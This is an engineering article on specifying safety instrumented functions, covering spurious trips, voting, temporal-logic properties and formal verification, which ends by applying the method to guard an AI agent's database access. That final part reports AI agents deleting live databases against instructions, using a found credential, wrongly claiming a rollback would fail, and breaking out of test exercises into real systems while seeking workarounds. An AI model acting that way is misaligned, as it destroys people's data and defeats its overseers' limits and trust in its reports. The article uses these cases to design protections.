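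*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) describes a 2004 accident at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve closed while the reactor was under pressure, but workers could easily override it with an air hose, without a supervisor present. A worker cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake, overrode its interlock and released flammable gas. The explosion killed five people. The override existed for emergencies, not because of spurious trips, but operators tired of spurious trips could misuse a similar one.

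A spurious trip can itself be a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that needlessly closes the outlet of an oil separator. In such cases, the hazard study should list the spurious trip as an initiating event.

### How dangerous start-ups are

A CSB safety digest states that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The figure comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body. The book cites a 1992 list of large property losses.

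The digest also attributes half of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, citing "a 2010 study". The study is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article by two ExxonMobil engineers in the magazine Chemical Processing. They write that plants spend less than 10% of their time in transient operations but have more than half of their incidents then. Their definition of transient operations includes reactor runaways and losses of containment, so many accidents would count simply because they were accidents.

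The engineers cite earlier articles by the consultant Duguid. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) reports that 45% of 1,000 major incidents happened outside normal operation, a category that includes maintenance.

Two other counts cover start-up alone. In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses in the Onshore Oil*, Jarvis and Goddard (2017) reviewed 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. Nineteen happened during start-up and, by their percentages, about 36 during normal operation. If plants spent 2% of their time starting up and 90% running normally, an hour of start-up would be about 24 times as dangerous as a normal hour. But Jarvis and Goddard did not collect those times, so the real multiple could be quite different. The share is lower in CSB (2005). Of the 38 significant incidents the CSB had investigated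 since 1998, 3 happened while staff were starting up continuous equipment, and those 3 killed 22 people.

These counts all leave out the start-ups that went well, so a specifier can't use them to calculate the chance that a restart causes an accident. They also don't separate restarts after a spurious trip from restarts after months of maintenance. Some of the dangers in CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), such as modified equipment and staff who have worked long hours during the shutdown, mainly follow maintenance, but time pressure, inexact instructions and lack of practice can affect any restart. The chance of an accident when a particular reactor restarts has to come from a hazard study of its restart procedure.

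Reducing the number of trips may also make each restart riskier. Clarke points out that operators on modern plants can go years without experiencing a start-up or an emergency. He recommends practice on a simulator and a drill on each main scenario every three years.

### What causes them

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three events. In a spurious operation, one component acts without a demand. In a spurious trip, enough components do so to carry out the whole function. In a spurious shutdown, part or all of the process stops. If a reactor has three sensors and two must agree, a false high reading from one is only a spurious operation. The example reactor has one sensor, so the same false reading leads to all three events.

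| Cause | Example in the reactor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| safe failure of a component | solenoid burns out | better component, or voting |
| false reading | electrical interference pushes the signal past 100 °C | shielding, or a filter that still meets the time limit |
| trip point too close to normal operation | trip at 92 °C, which ordinary disturbances can reach | higher trip point |
| loss of power | supply to the solenoid fails | second power supply |
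| response to a detected fault | diagnostics find a faulty sensor, and the logic closes the valve | spare sensor |

If the whole site loses power, the cooling pump stops too, so closing the feed valve is the right response. The trip is spurious only if the safety system loses its own power supply while the cooling still works.

Voting does not help against some false readings. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that respond to reflected sunlight or to a real flame from welding. Three identical detectors pointing the same way could all give the same false reading.

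Tripping the plant on detected faults can add many spurious trips. Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2010) gives typical figures for a temperature transmitter with a high trip: it has 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, 30% of them are safe, and diagnostics detect half of the rest. If the logic also trips the plant on those detected faults, the transmitter's spurious trip rate rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.25 × 10⁻⁶ an hour.

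For the example reactor, suppose the failures that close the valve needlessly occur at 10⁻⁶ an hour in the sensor, 10⁻⁷ in the logic solver and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the valve. Any one of them trips the reactor, so the rates add up:

*(1 + 0.1 + 2) × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.027 trips a year*

That is one spurious trip in 37 years. A badly chosen trip point could easily cause more trips than the hardware does. If ordinary disturbances reached the trip point once in two years, they would cause 18 times as many.

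### How voting affects both kinds of failure

If a function has more than one sensor, the designer has to choose how many must agree before it acts. If *k* out of *n* must agree, the function still works after *n − k* dangerous failures, and it takes *k* false signals to trip it. Changes that make the function more likely to act on a demand therefore tend to increase spurious trips too.

Ye notes that the IEC standards give no formulas for the spurious trip rate, so engineers take them from textbooks and technical reports. In the table, λ is the safe failure rate of one sensor, β is the share of those failures that affect all sensors at once, and R is the repair time. The numbers are calculated with the reactor's λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, a β of 10% and a 72-hour repair time. The PFD is calculated with tests every six months, a dangerous failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour per sensor, and the same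 β.

| Sensors that must agree | Spurious trip rate | Trips a year | PFD of the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| one out of one | λ | 0.0088 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| one out of two | 2λ | 0.0175 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| two out of two | 2λ²R + βλ | 0.0009 | 13.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| two out of three | 6λ²R + βλ | 0.0009 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the last formula, the term 6λ²R multiplies the combined rate at which any of the three sensors fails first, 3λ, by the probability that either of the other two fails while technicians repair it, 2λR. The term βλ adds the events that affect all three sensors at once. The formula for one out of two is slightly too high because an event that affects both sensors trips the reactor only once, so the exact rate is (2 − β)λ.

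Two-out-of-three voting gives nearly the best result in both columns, so it is worth paying for a third sensor. But common causes account for more than 99% of its remaining spurious trips, so the calculated trip rate is only as accurate as the estimate of β. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against using the β estimated for dangerous failures for spurious trips, because the causes can differ. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close needlessly.

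For valves, the voting depends on the piping. Two valves in series in the feed line are a one-out-of-two arrangement, since either can stop the flow. If the line splits into two branches with a valve in each, both valves must close to stop it. With six-monthly tests, the branched valves alone would have a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻³, which misses the reactor's target.

### When the limit is a safety requirement

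Suppose the designers double the reactor's sensor and valve so that either of each can trip it. The spurious trip rate becomes:

*(2 + 0.1 + 4) × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.053 trips a year*

Suppose also that one restart in 10,000 bursts the vessel because operators feed it while it is too cold. Spurious trips then add about 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, half of the 10⁻⁵ that the company tolerates. The next table compares this design with others, using a β of 5% for the valves and counting the relief device as before.

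| Design | PFD | Spurious trips a year | Bursts a year, missed demands | Bursts a year, restarts after spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one sensor, one valve | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.027 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| two sensors and two valves, both of each needed | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.003 | 13.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| two sensors and two valves, either of each enough | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.053 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
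| two out of three sensors, either of two valves | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.037 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Doubling the equipment reduces the PFD by a factor of about 15, but the total for the last two columns falls only from 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. If more than about one restart in 4,300 burst the vessel, doubling would make the reactor more dangerous, and an engineer could not tell this from the PFD alone.

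Genuine trips lead to restarts too. At 0.2 trips a year and the same one-in-10,000 chance of a burst per restart, they would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, twice the tolerable total. One planned start-up a year would cause another 10⁻⁴. Changing the voting can't fix that, so the company has to make restarting safer.

Suppose the plant adds the separate function that blocks the feed until the vessel is warm, and that function fails once in 100 restarts. One restart in a million would then burst the vessel. Even with one sensor and one valve, the reactor could have about two spurious trips a year before the total reached 10⁻⁵. The spurious trip limit matters most for safety when a hurried restart is much more dangerous than a planned one, or when the plant would otherwise seldom restart.

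### Choose the limit

Once the restart is reasonably safe, cost usually leads to a stricter limit than safety does. If a trip cost €200,000 in lost production, the single chain's spurious trips would cost about €5,400 a year on average. Adding two sensors with two-out-of-three voting would save about €1,600 a year, or €32,000 over 20 years. The owner can compare that saving with the price of buying and testing the sensors. The saving is small because the valve causes about two-thirds of the trips.

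Spurious trips that seem negligible for one function can add up to a nuisance across a plant. A hundred functions like the reactor's would cause 2.7 spurious trips a year. If each trip stopped the whole plant and the owner would accept only one spurious shutdown every two years, each function could cause at most 0.005 spurious trips a year. With three voting sensors, the reactor's function would still cause 0.019 a year, so the owner would need a better valve or a higher limit.

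For the reactor, a reasonable entry would be "at most 0.03 spurious trips a year from all causes, including false readings and loss of the system's own power supply". Without the list of causes, a supplier might count only component failures. The single chain's rate of 0.027 a year leaves only 0.003 for other causes, so the designer would have to show that those causes are very rare or add the voting sensors.

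Staff can check this rate much more easily than the PFD, because every spurious trip is obvious when it happens. At 0.027 a year, the chance of two or more in the first five years is less than 1%. If two do occur, staff should look for a loose connection or a badly chosen trip point before they attribute the trips to chance.

### Spurious trip levels

Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* describes a proposed scale for spurious trips. Companies could apply it to a whole function or to a single device. Each level covers a tenfold range in the probability that the function fails safe, starting with 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at level 1. Higher levels mean fewer spurious trips, and the scale has no highest level.

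The IEC has no matching scale, probably because Risknowlogy's level represents asset loss rather than risk reduction. How much loss a company can bear depends on its finances and insurance. Each SIL also comes with design rules, but the standards have no comparable set for preventing spurious trips.

The scale is less useful than a rate. If the probability refers to one year, the reactor's single chain and its doubled version are both at level 1, although one trips twice as often as the other. The levels are also out of proportion to the cost of a trip. In an example calibration, a trip that costs €100,000 to €500,000 requires level 1, and one that costs €20 million to €50 million requires level 6. The more expensive trip costs at most 500 times as much, but it has to be 100,000 times as rare.

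## Write the specification as a formal property

The reactor's specification now has numbers in all its main fields, but two careful engineers could still read it differently. For example, they might disagree about whether the valve still has to close if the reading reaches 100 °C and drops to 99 °C five seconds later. A formal property is a requirement written in mathematical logic, so that any behaviour of the reactor either satisfies it or does not. Engineers can also use formal properties in proofs, for example to show that closing a valve on time keeps the vessel from bursting.

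### Translate the reactor's fields

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | true temperature of the contents, in °C |
| m | temperature that the sensor reports, in °C |
| I | the feed is isolated, meaning below 0.5% of its normal rate |
| R | an operator resets the function while m is below 100 |
| ∧, ¬, → | "and", "not", "if … then" |
| □ | at every moment from now on |
| ◇≤10 | at some moment within the next 10 seconds |
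| I W R | I stays true until R, or for ever if R never happens |

The main requirement on the function is:

*□ (m ≥ 100 → ◇≤10 (I ∧ (I W R)))*

In words, whenever the reading is 100 °C or more, the feed stops within 10 seconds and stays off until an operator resets the function. The valve has to close even if the reading peaks only briefly and drops back to 99 °C. The letter I appears twice because "I W R" is also true if the reset comes before the feed stops. Without the first I, an operator could satisfy the formula by pressing reset when the reading fell to 99 °C, even if the valve had never moved.

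The definition of R closes another loophole. If a reset counted at any temperature, a reset button stuck down would let the valve reopen as soon as it closed, and the feed would need to stop for only an instant every 10 seconds. Lamport (1993), in *Hybrid Systems in TLA+*, points out a similar gap in a published requirement for a gas burner, whose flame must go out within 60 seconds once nobody is requesting heat. The flame could keep burning indefinitely and still comply if it went out briefly every 59.9 seconds.

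A valve that was welded shut would satisfy the reactor's formula perfectly. The specification therefore also needs the converse, which limits spurious trips:

*□ (V → (¬R S (m ≥ 100)))*

Here V means that the function is holding the valve closed, and S means "since". The function may hold the valve closed only if the reading has reached 100 °C and nobody has reset the function since then. A full version would also allow manual shutdown and detected faults as reasons to hold it closed.

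That version suits the programmer, because the program can respond only to the reading. To count spurious trips, the owner should replace "m ≥ 100" with "T ≥ 98", since a healthy sensor may read 2 °C too high. Otherwise a trip caused by electrical interference would not count. The owner also has to leave detected faults off the list of permitted reasons. Nobody can promise that the formula will always hold, because solenoids burn out, so the specification limits violations to 0.03 a year.

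The reliability requirement is a conditional probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

*P(function fails | demand) ≤ 5 × 10⁻³*

The definition of "fails" needs to use the true temperature. If the sensor is stuck at 80 °C, m never reaches 100, and the first formula remains true while the vessel heats up and bursts. A working sensor can read at most 4 °C below the temperature of the contents, 2 °C from error and 2 °C from lag. The function as a whole therefore fails if the feed is still flowing 10 seconds after the contents reach 104 °C.

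Logics for such claims exist. *Verification of Linear Duration Properties over Continuous Time Markov Chains* gives the example of an alarm bell that rings within 10 seconds with a probability of at least 95%. It also notes that many important properties depend on the total time a system spends in some state. Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, present a logic for these, again using a gas burner. Unburned gas leaks for a moment whenever the burner ignites or its flame fails. If Leak is 1 during a leak and 0 otherwise, the requirement for any period of at least 60 seconds, from time *b* to time *e*, is:

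*20 × ∫ Leak dt ≤ e − b*

Gas may therefore leak for at most 1/20 of the time. The design meets this limit by requiring the controller to stop any leak within one second and then keep the gas off for 30 seconds. The worst case is a 63-second period with three one-second leaks, in which gas leaks for 1/21 of the time.

The reactor's limit on bypasses has the same form. If B is 1 while the function is bypassed and feed can enter the vessel, a suitable limit for any period of one year is:

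*∫ B dt ≤ 14 hours*

Fourteen hours add 1.6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). With the 3.3 × 10⁻³ from hidden failures, the total is 4.9 × 10⁻³, just below the target.

### Why the deadline matters

Suppose the specification required only that the feed stop eventually. If the valve were still open three hours after the reading reached 100 °C, and the vessel had already ruptured, the record would still not prove a violation, because the valve could still close later.

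Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this difference precise. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. In a safety property, every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right. In a liveness property, any finite record could still continue in a way that satisfies the property. Let σ be an execution, σᵢ its first *i* states, α any finite sequence of states and β an infinite continuation. A property *P* is then:

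- a safety property if, for every σ not in *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is not in *P* for any β
- a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in *P*

"Eventually stops" is a liveness property, while "stops within 10 seconds" is a safety property. A monitor can check the safety property with a timer that starts when the reading reaches 100 °C. If the feed is still flowing after 10 seconds, the function has violated its specification, and the monitor can stop the feed pump instead. In the worst case, it must do so within 170 seconds to save the vessel.

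Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that deadlines have this effect because time keeps moving. If the clock in a model could stop after 9.9 seconds, the deadline would never pass and the valve could stay open without violating the specification. Whoever builds the model therefore has to rule out a clock that stops.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. An ordinary "until", for example, combines "the feed stays off before the reset" with "a reset eventually happens". The second part would require someone to restart the reactor even if it was beyond repair. The reactor's formula leaves that part out by using W, often called "weak until".

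Deadlines also make it easier to check a specification for contradictions. In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that an algorithm can always determine whether at least one behaviour satisfies a given formula in a logic that can express time-bounded responses. In principle, a computer could therefore detect when one function has to close a valve while another has to keep it open.

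The reliability requirement is different because no single record can refute it. A function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ can fail on its first demand.

Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI use "safety" more loosely than researchers in formal methods do. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour. An AI safety specification could therefore include "the agent eventually hands back control", even though no monitor could detect a violation.

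### From the function to the vessel

The owner wants more than a closed valve. The property that matters for the plant is:

*□ (T < 120)*

It does not follow from the function's property alone, because it also depends on the chemistry and the sensor. The proof needs these assumptions:

- Below 120 °C, the contents never heat up faster than 4 °C a minute.
- The sensor reads at most 2 °C too low and lags by at most 30 seconds.
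- Once the feed is off, the temperature rises for at most 60 seconds, and then falls until the reset.

If the reading never reaches 100 °C, the contents never exceed 104 °C. If it does, the temperature is limited as follows:

| Seconds after the reading reaches 100 °C | Highest possible T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.0 °C | sensor error and lag |
| 10 | 104.7 °C | the function has isolated the feed |
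| 70 | 108.7 °C | the remaining chemical has stopped heating the vessel |

The whole calculation in one line is:

*100 + 2 + 4 × (30 + 10 + 60)/60 = 100 + 2 + 6.7 ≈ 109 °C*

Only the second row uses the function's property. If a recipe heated the reactor by 12 °C a minute, the same line would give 122 °C. The vessel would burst even though the function satisfied its property on every demand and any proof that its software was correct was still valid.

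Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, separate the two kinds of statement. They describe monitored quantities, such as the reactor's temperature, and controlled quantities, such as its feed rate, as functions of time. A relation called NAT, for nature, contains the combinations that the environment allows, and one called REQ contains those that the system should permit. The 4 °C a minute belongs in NAT, and closing the valve belongs in REQ. Designers may assume that combinations outside NAT never occur, so if NAT wrongly leaves some out, they have no reason to prepare for them.

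The full method is called the four-variable model because it adds the computer's inputs and outputs. For the reactor, these are the sensor signal and the solenoid current. The sensor links the temperature to the signal, and the valve links the current to the feed rate. The software has to produce the right feed rate using the sensor and the valve, so the proof includes sensor error.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, draws a similar line. A requirement is a condition on the environment, whereas a specification gives an implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave, who developed this approach with Jackson, adds domain knowledge as the third element. For the reactor, the three fit together like this:

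*domain knowledge ∧ specification → requirement*

The programmer of the logic solver needs only the specification, but a chemist has to confirm that the reactor heats by at most 4 °C a minute. In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model supplies this domain knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the cautious side. Using the reactor's maximum heating rate is cautious in this way, since many demands will heat the vessel more slowly.

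Lamport's gas burner shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The original requirement was that gas must not leak for more than 4 seconds in any 30. Lamport considered it more natural to limit the concentration of gas, and proved that the timing rule keeps it below a chosen maximum if:

*maximum ≥ 4ρ × (1 + 1/(1 − e^(−30δ)))*

Here ρ is the rate at which a leak raises the concentration, and δ is the rate at which the gas disperses. If a leak adds 0.5 percentage points a second and δ is 0.1 per second, the formula gives 4.1%, which is below the roughly 5% at which methane can burn in air. If a blocked vent reduces δ to 0.01, the formula gives 9.7%, and the proof no longer rules out an explosion, even though the controller still obeys the four-second rule.

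### Properties that are true for the wrong reason

At 0.2 demands a year, the reactor has a 37% chance of running for five years without a demand. If the reading never reaches 100 °C in that time, the function's formula is true even if the valve has seized, because the formula's condition is never met. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Alpern and Schneider mention the same effect, where a requirement that one event lead to another holds on an execution in which neither event happens.

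A clean record is therefore evidence about the valve only if it contains a reading of 100 °C, which a proof test can provide. An engineer who uses a computer to check a model of the function should also have it look for a run in which the reading reaches 100 °C. If the model has no such run, the formal proof gives no evidence about the valve.

Leaving the condition out of the reliability requirement causes a related problem. Suppose the specification limited the probability that the function fails on any given day to 5 × 10⁻³. A demand occurs on only about one day in 1,800, so a reactor with no safety function would comply, because its daily probability of failure would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. A daily limit as strict as the conditional requirement would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, and it would have to change whenever the demand rate did.

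Plant modes are easy to forget because □ covers every moment, including those when a technician has bypassed the function and is heating its sensor in a bath. The formula needs two more conditions, with M for the modes in which feed can enter the vessel:

*□ ((M ∧ ¬B ∧ m ≥ 100) → ◇≤10 (I ∧ (I W R)))*

Every condition on the left also exempts the cases where it is false. If M meant only normal production, the valve could stay open during a runaway at start-up without violating the formula. Similarly, ¬B exempts the time when a bypass is in place, even if someone has forgotten to remove it, so the 14-hour limit has to remain as a separate requirement.

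The assumptions in the proof depend on the mode too. After a cold start, the temperature can rise for much longer than 60 seconds once the feed stops, so the vessel could burst even if the function closes the valve on time.

### Darlington and FRET

Engineers have used formal requirements for real shutdown software. The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario has two independent computer systems that shut down a reactor when its readings become dangerous. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) reports that these were the first software-based safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant, and that the regulator had no experience judging such systems.

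The regulator asked Parnas for advice. In 1989 and 1990, one team worked out from the finished code what each subprogram did, and another compared the results with a mathematical description of the required behaviour. The delay to the station was extremely expensive. The regulator then granted a temporary licence that allowed no changes to the software, and told the owner to redesign the software so that future changes would be easier to verify.

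For the redesign, engineers wrote the requirements mathematically from the start. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, describe the tables they used, in which each row gives a condition and a result. For the example reactor, the logic would look like this:

| Condition | Command to the feed valve |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 100 | close |
| m < 100, and an operator presses reset | open |
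| m < 100, and nobody presses reset | same as before |

The conditions must cover every case without overlapping. If someone wrote "m > 100" in the first row, a tool would report that no row applies at exactly 100 °C. Nuclear engineers with no training in logic could read these tables. Lawford and Wassyng consider this readability the first priority in choosing a formal method.

The software design had more than 200 blocks, and the team verified about 70% of them with an automated theorem prover. They verified the rest, including the timing constraints, by careful manual argument, so the reactor's 10-second requirement would have been among the harder parts. They also repeated all the tools' checks by hand, because regulators give little credit to a tool whose own errors could go unnoticed. Lawford and Wassyng warn against using proofs as a reason to test less, because a test, unlike a proof,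 checks the real system rather than a model of it.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes such requirements easier to write. An engineer writes a sentence in restricted English, and FRET turns it into temporal logic. The fields of the sentence closely resemble those of a safety requirements specification (SRS):

| FRET field | Entry for the reactor | SRS field |
|---|---|---|
| scope | while feed can enter the vessel | plant modes |
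| condition | whenever the reading is at least 100 °C | trip point |
| component | the high-temperature trip | description of the function |
| timing | within 10 seconds | response time |
| response | the feed is isolated | output action and safe state |

In FRET, "whenever" makes a requirement apply at every moment its condition is true, while "upon" makes it apply only when the condition becomes true. If the reactor's requirement used "upon" and an operator could reset the function while the reading was still above 100 °C, the valve could stay open until the reading had dropped to 100 °C or below and then risen above it again.

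In *Verifying PLC Programs via Monitors*, Fink, Mavridou and colleagues extended an existing link between FRET and PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking industrial controller programs. They tried it on the safety program of a small proton accelerator that CERN is building for public display. Engineers had formalised 15 requirements, and verification revealed bugs in the design and mistakes in the formalisation. In one case, the safety specification was incomplete, so the program could switch on a radio-frequency output without the correct signal from a pressure switch.

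They also checked a control module that CERN uses in hundreds of installations. After an interlock trips, the module's output should stay in its fail-safe position until someone acknowledges the trip, much as the reactor's feed stays off until reset. The tools found a case in which it did not, but this was correct behaviour that nobody had documented. For another property of the same module, one tool reported that the property held when others had found a counterexample, and the tool's developers confirmed the mistake. That supports Lawford and Wassyng's advice to check the same property with two different tools.

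All of this concerns software. In the reactor, the logic solver accounts for only one of the 10 seconds, and a proof about its program would not reveal a sticking valve.

### Fields with no logical counterpart

Proof testing, repair and competence are hard to express in these formulas. A specifier could write "a test at least every six months" as a deadline, but a technician could meet it by feeding a simulated signal into the logic solver, without testing the sensor. The test procedure therefore has to stay in ordinary language. A formula can limit repairs to 72 hours, but it cannot ensure that a spare valve is in stock or a specialist is available. Competence cannot be measured like temperature or feed rate, and the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 covers it under management of functional safety instead of listing it among the contents of the SRS.

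The reliability requirement still depends on all three. If technicians tested the reactor's function every two years instead of every six months, its PFD would be more than twice the target. The formulas for temperature, feed and reset would not change, and the reactor could keep satisfying them for years before a demand revealed that the valve was stuck.

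## Fill in the functional requirements for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a company's computers as well as write text. Suppose a software company gives an agent write access to its live database of 50,000 customer records. The agent corrects errors, reorganises tables and deletes the records of customers who have closed their accounts. It could also delete records the company needs. To describe the protection against this, a specifier can fill in most of the same fields as for the reactor's function.

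### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

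On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for the cloud provider Railway, describes what happened. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it full control of the account, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The company's founder complained that the backups were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The outage lasted 30 hours, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in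 nine seconds* reports, but Railway eventually recovered everything.

According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, another owner lost data in July 2026 when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

### Define the loss and fill in the sheet

The example company's hazardous event is "more than 2,000 customer records are missing from the database and from every copy". The threshold is 2,000 because the company could rebuild up to that many records by hand from old invoices. The entry mentions every copy because the harm becomes permanent only when the last copy is gone. "The agent deletes the database" would be a poor entry, since Lemkin got his data back after Replit's agent deleted his database.

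| Field | Entry for the database agent | Who supplies it | Does the formal property need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | more than 2,000 records missing from every copy | the company | yes |
| Demand | the agent submits a command that would remove needed records or their backups | the company's logs, the model developer's tests | the definition, but not the rate |
| Modes | whenever the agent can reach a credential that allows changes | the company | yes |
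| Trip point | 1,000 records deleted in 30 days, or any command that would delete a volume or backup | the company's database engineer | yes |
| Output action | hold the command | the database or cloud provider | yes |
| Response time | before the command takes effect | the database or cloud provider | yes, as an order of events |
| Safe state | records complete, website working, agent unable to make changes | the company's engineers | yes |
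| Reset | a named engineer approves the command | the company | yes |

Let D mean that the agent has submitted a command that reaches the trip point, C that this command takes effect, and H that the engineer approves it. With the symbols from the reactor's formula, the property of the function is:

*□ (D → (¬C W H))*

In words, such a command never takes effect unless an engineer approves it first. The formula has no deadline, because a held command can wait forever without harming the records.

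To conclude from this property that the records are safe, the company has to make assumptions about its own systems, as the reactor's owner did about the chemistry. It has to assume that every route to the data passes through the check, that the count of deleted records is correct, and that the engineer won't approve a harmful command. At PocketOS the first assumption would have been false, because Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours but the programming interface the agent used had no delay. A reactor would have the same flaw if an open pipe bypassed its shut-off valve.

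The model's developer supplies very little of this sheet. After a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, its owner Grigorev added more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* points out that none of these measures changed the agent.

### The agent creates the demands

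Here the demand is the agent's own command. Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks a year and submits a harmful deletion in one task out of 2,000. The function then faces five demands a year, which puts it in high demand mode. If the company changes the model or gives the agent harder tasks, the rate can change a lot from one day to the next, whereas the reactor's demands come from pumps and valves, which fail at fairly steady rates.

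The best evidence of how much it can vary comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Several Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real companies' systems. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

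If the same ratio applied to the database, replacing the better model with the worse one would raise the demand rate from 5 a year to about 13. It may not apply, because Anthropic designed the exercises so that the only solution was out of bounds. Newer models weren't better in every test. When one incident was replayed, Opus 5 stopped less often than the model that had caused the incident.

The rate also changes within a single task. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Lemkin's code freeze may have had the same weakness. An instruction in the conversation can reduce the number of demands, but it cannot replace the function, because the agent can still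 ignore it.

One easy way to reduce demands is to let the agent abandon its task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for ending it did not work. The model tried seven more times, and during the run it also broke into an unrelated organisation's machine. In another incident, the target shut down partway through. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point and offered a working way to abandon the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns.

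Demands from an agent are not independent of one another because, unlike a failed cooling pump, an agent may try to get around the safety function. If the function blocks a deletion, the agent may submit another command that has the same effect, so one bad task could produce dozens of demands. When Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a malicious software package, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and tried to find money to pay for one before it found a provider that worked.

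People can also change the rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Similarly, staff who have watched an agent work well for six months may start giving it riskier tasks.

The entry for modes has to include tests and internal use. Replit's agent acted during a freeze, and the PocketOS agent was working in staging, an area for trying out changes. Anthropic's models were running tests without the safeguards its released models have. Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own incidents are good evidence for that.

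### Count records or estimate harm

The function can act on something it can count or look up, or on an estimate of how harmful a command would be.

| Variable | Kind | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| customer records deleted in the last 30 days | exact | overwritten records; deletion of a whole storage volume |
| tables, volumes and backups that the command would touch | exact | wrong changes to a table the agent is allowed to edit |
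| whether the connection leads to the live database | exact | harmful changes during permitted work on live data |
| the agent's own view of whether this is a test | estimate | cases where the agent is mistaken |
| probability of harm, according to a separate model | estimate | harm that the model fails to predict |

If the function counts deleted records, the specifier can justify the trip point in the same way as the reactor's. Customers closing their accounts cause at most 20 deletions a day, or 600 in 30 days. A trip point of 1,000 is between that number and the limit of 2,000. It doesn't rely on the backups, because the agent may have reached those too.

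The count has to cover a long period, or the agent could stay below the limit by deleting in small batches. Even with a 30-day count, an agent that deleted 33 records a day would never trip the function, and would have deleted more than 2,000 records by the end of the 61st day. Staff should therefore also compare the database with the billing system every month.

How well the function works depends on whether it counts records before or after the command takes effect. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. If an agent deleted records at that speed and a monitor reacted five seconds after the count reached 1,000, about 3,330 records would be gone. No trip point would be low enough, because about 2,330 records would be deleted during the delay alone. If the database instead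 counts the records a command would delete before running it, there is no delay to allow for.

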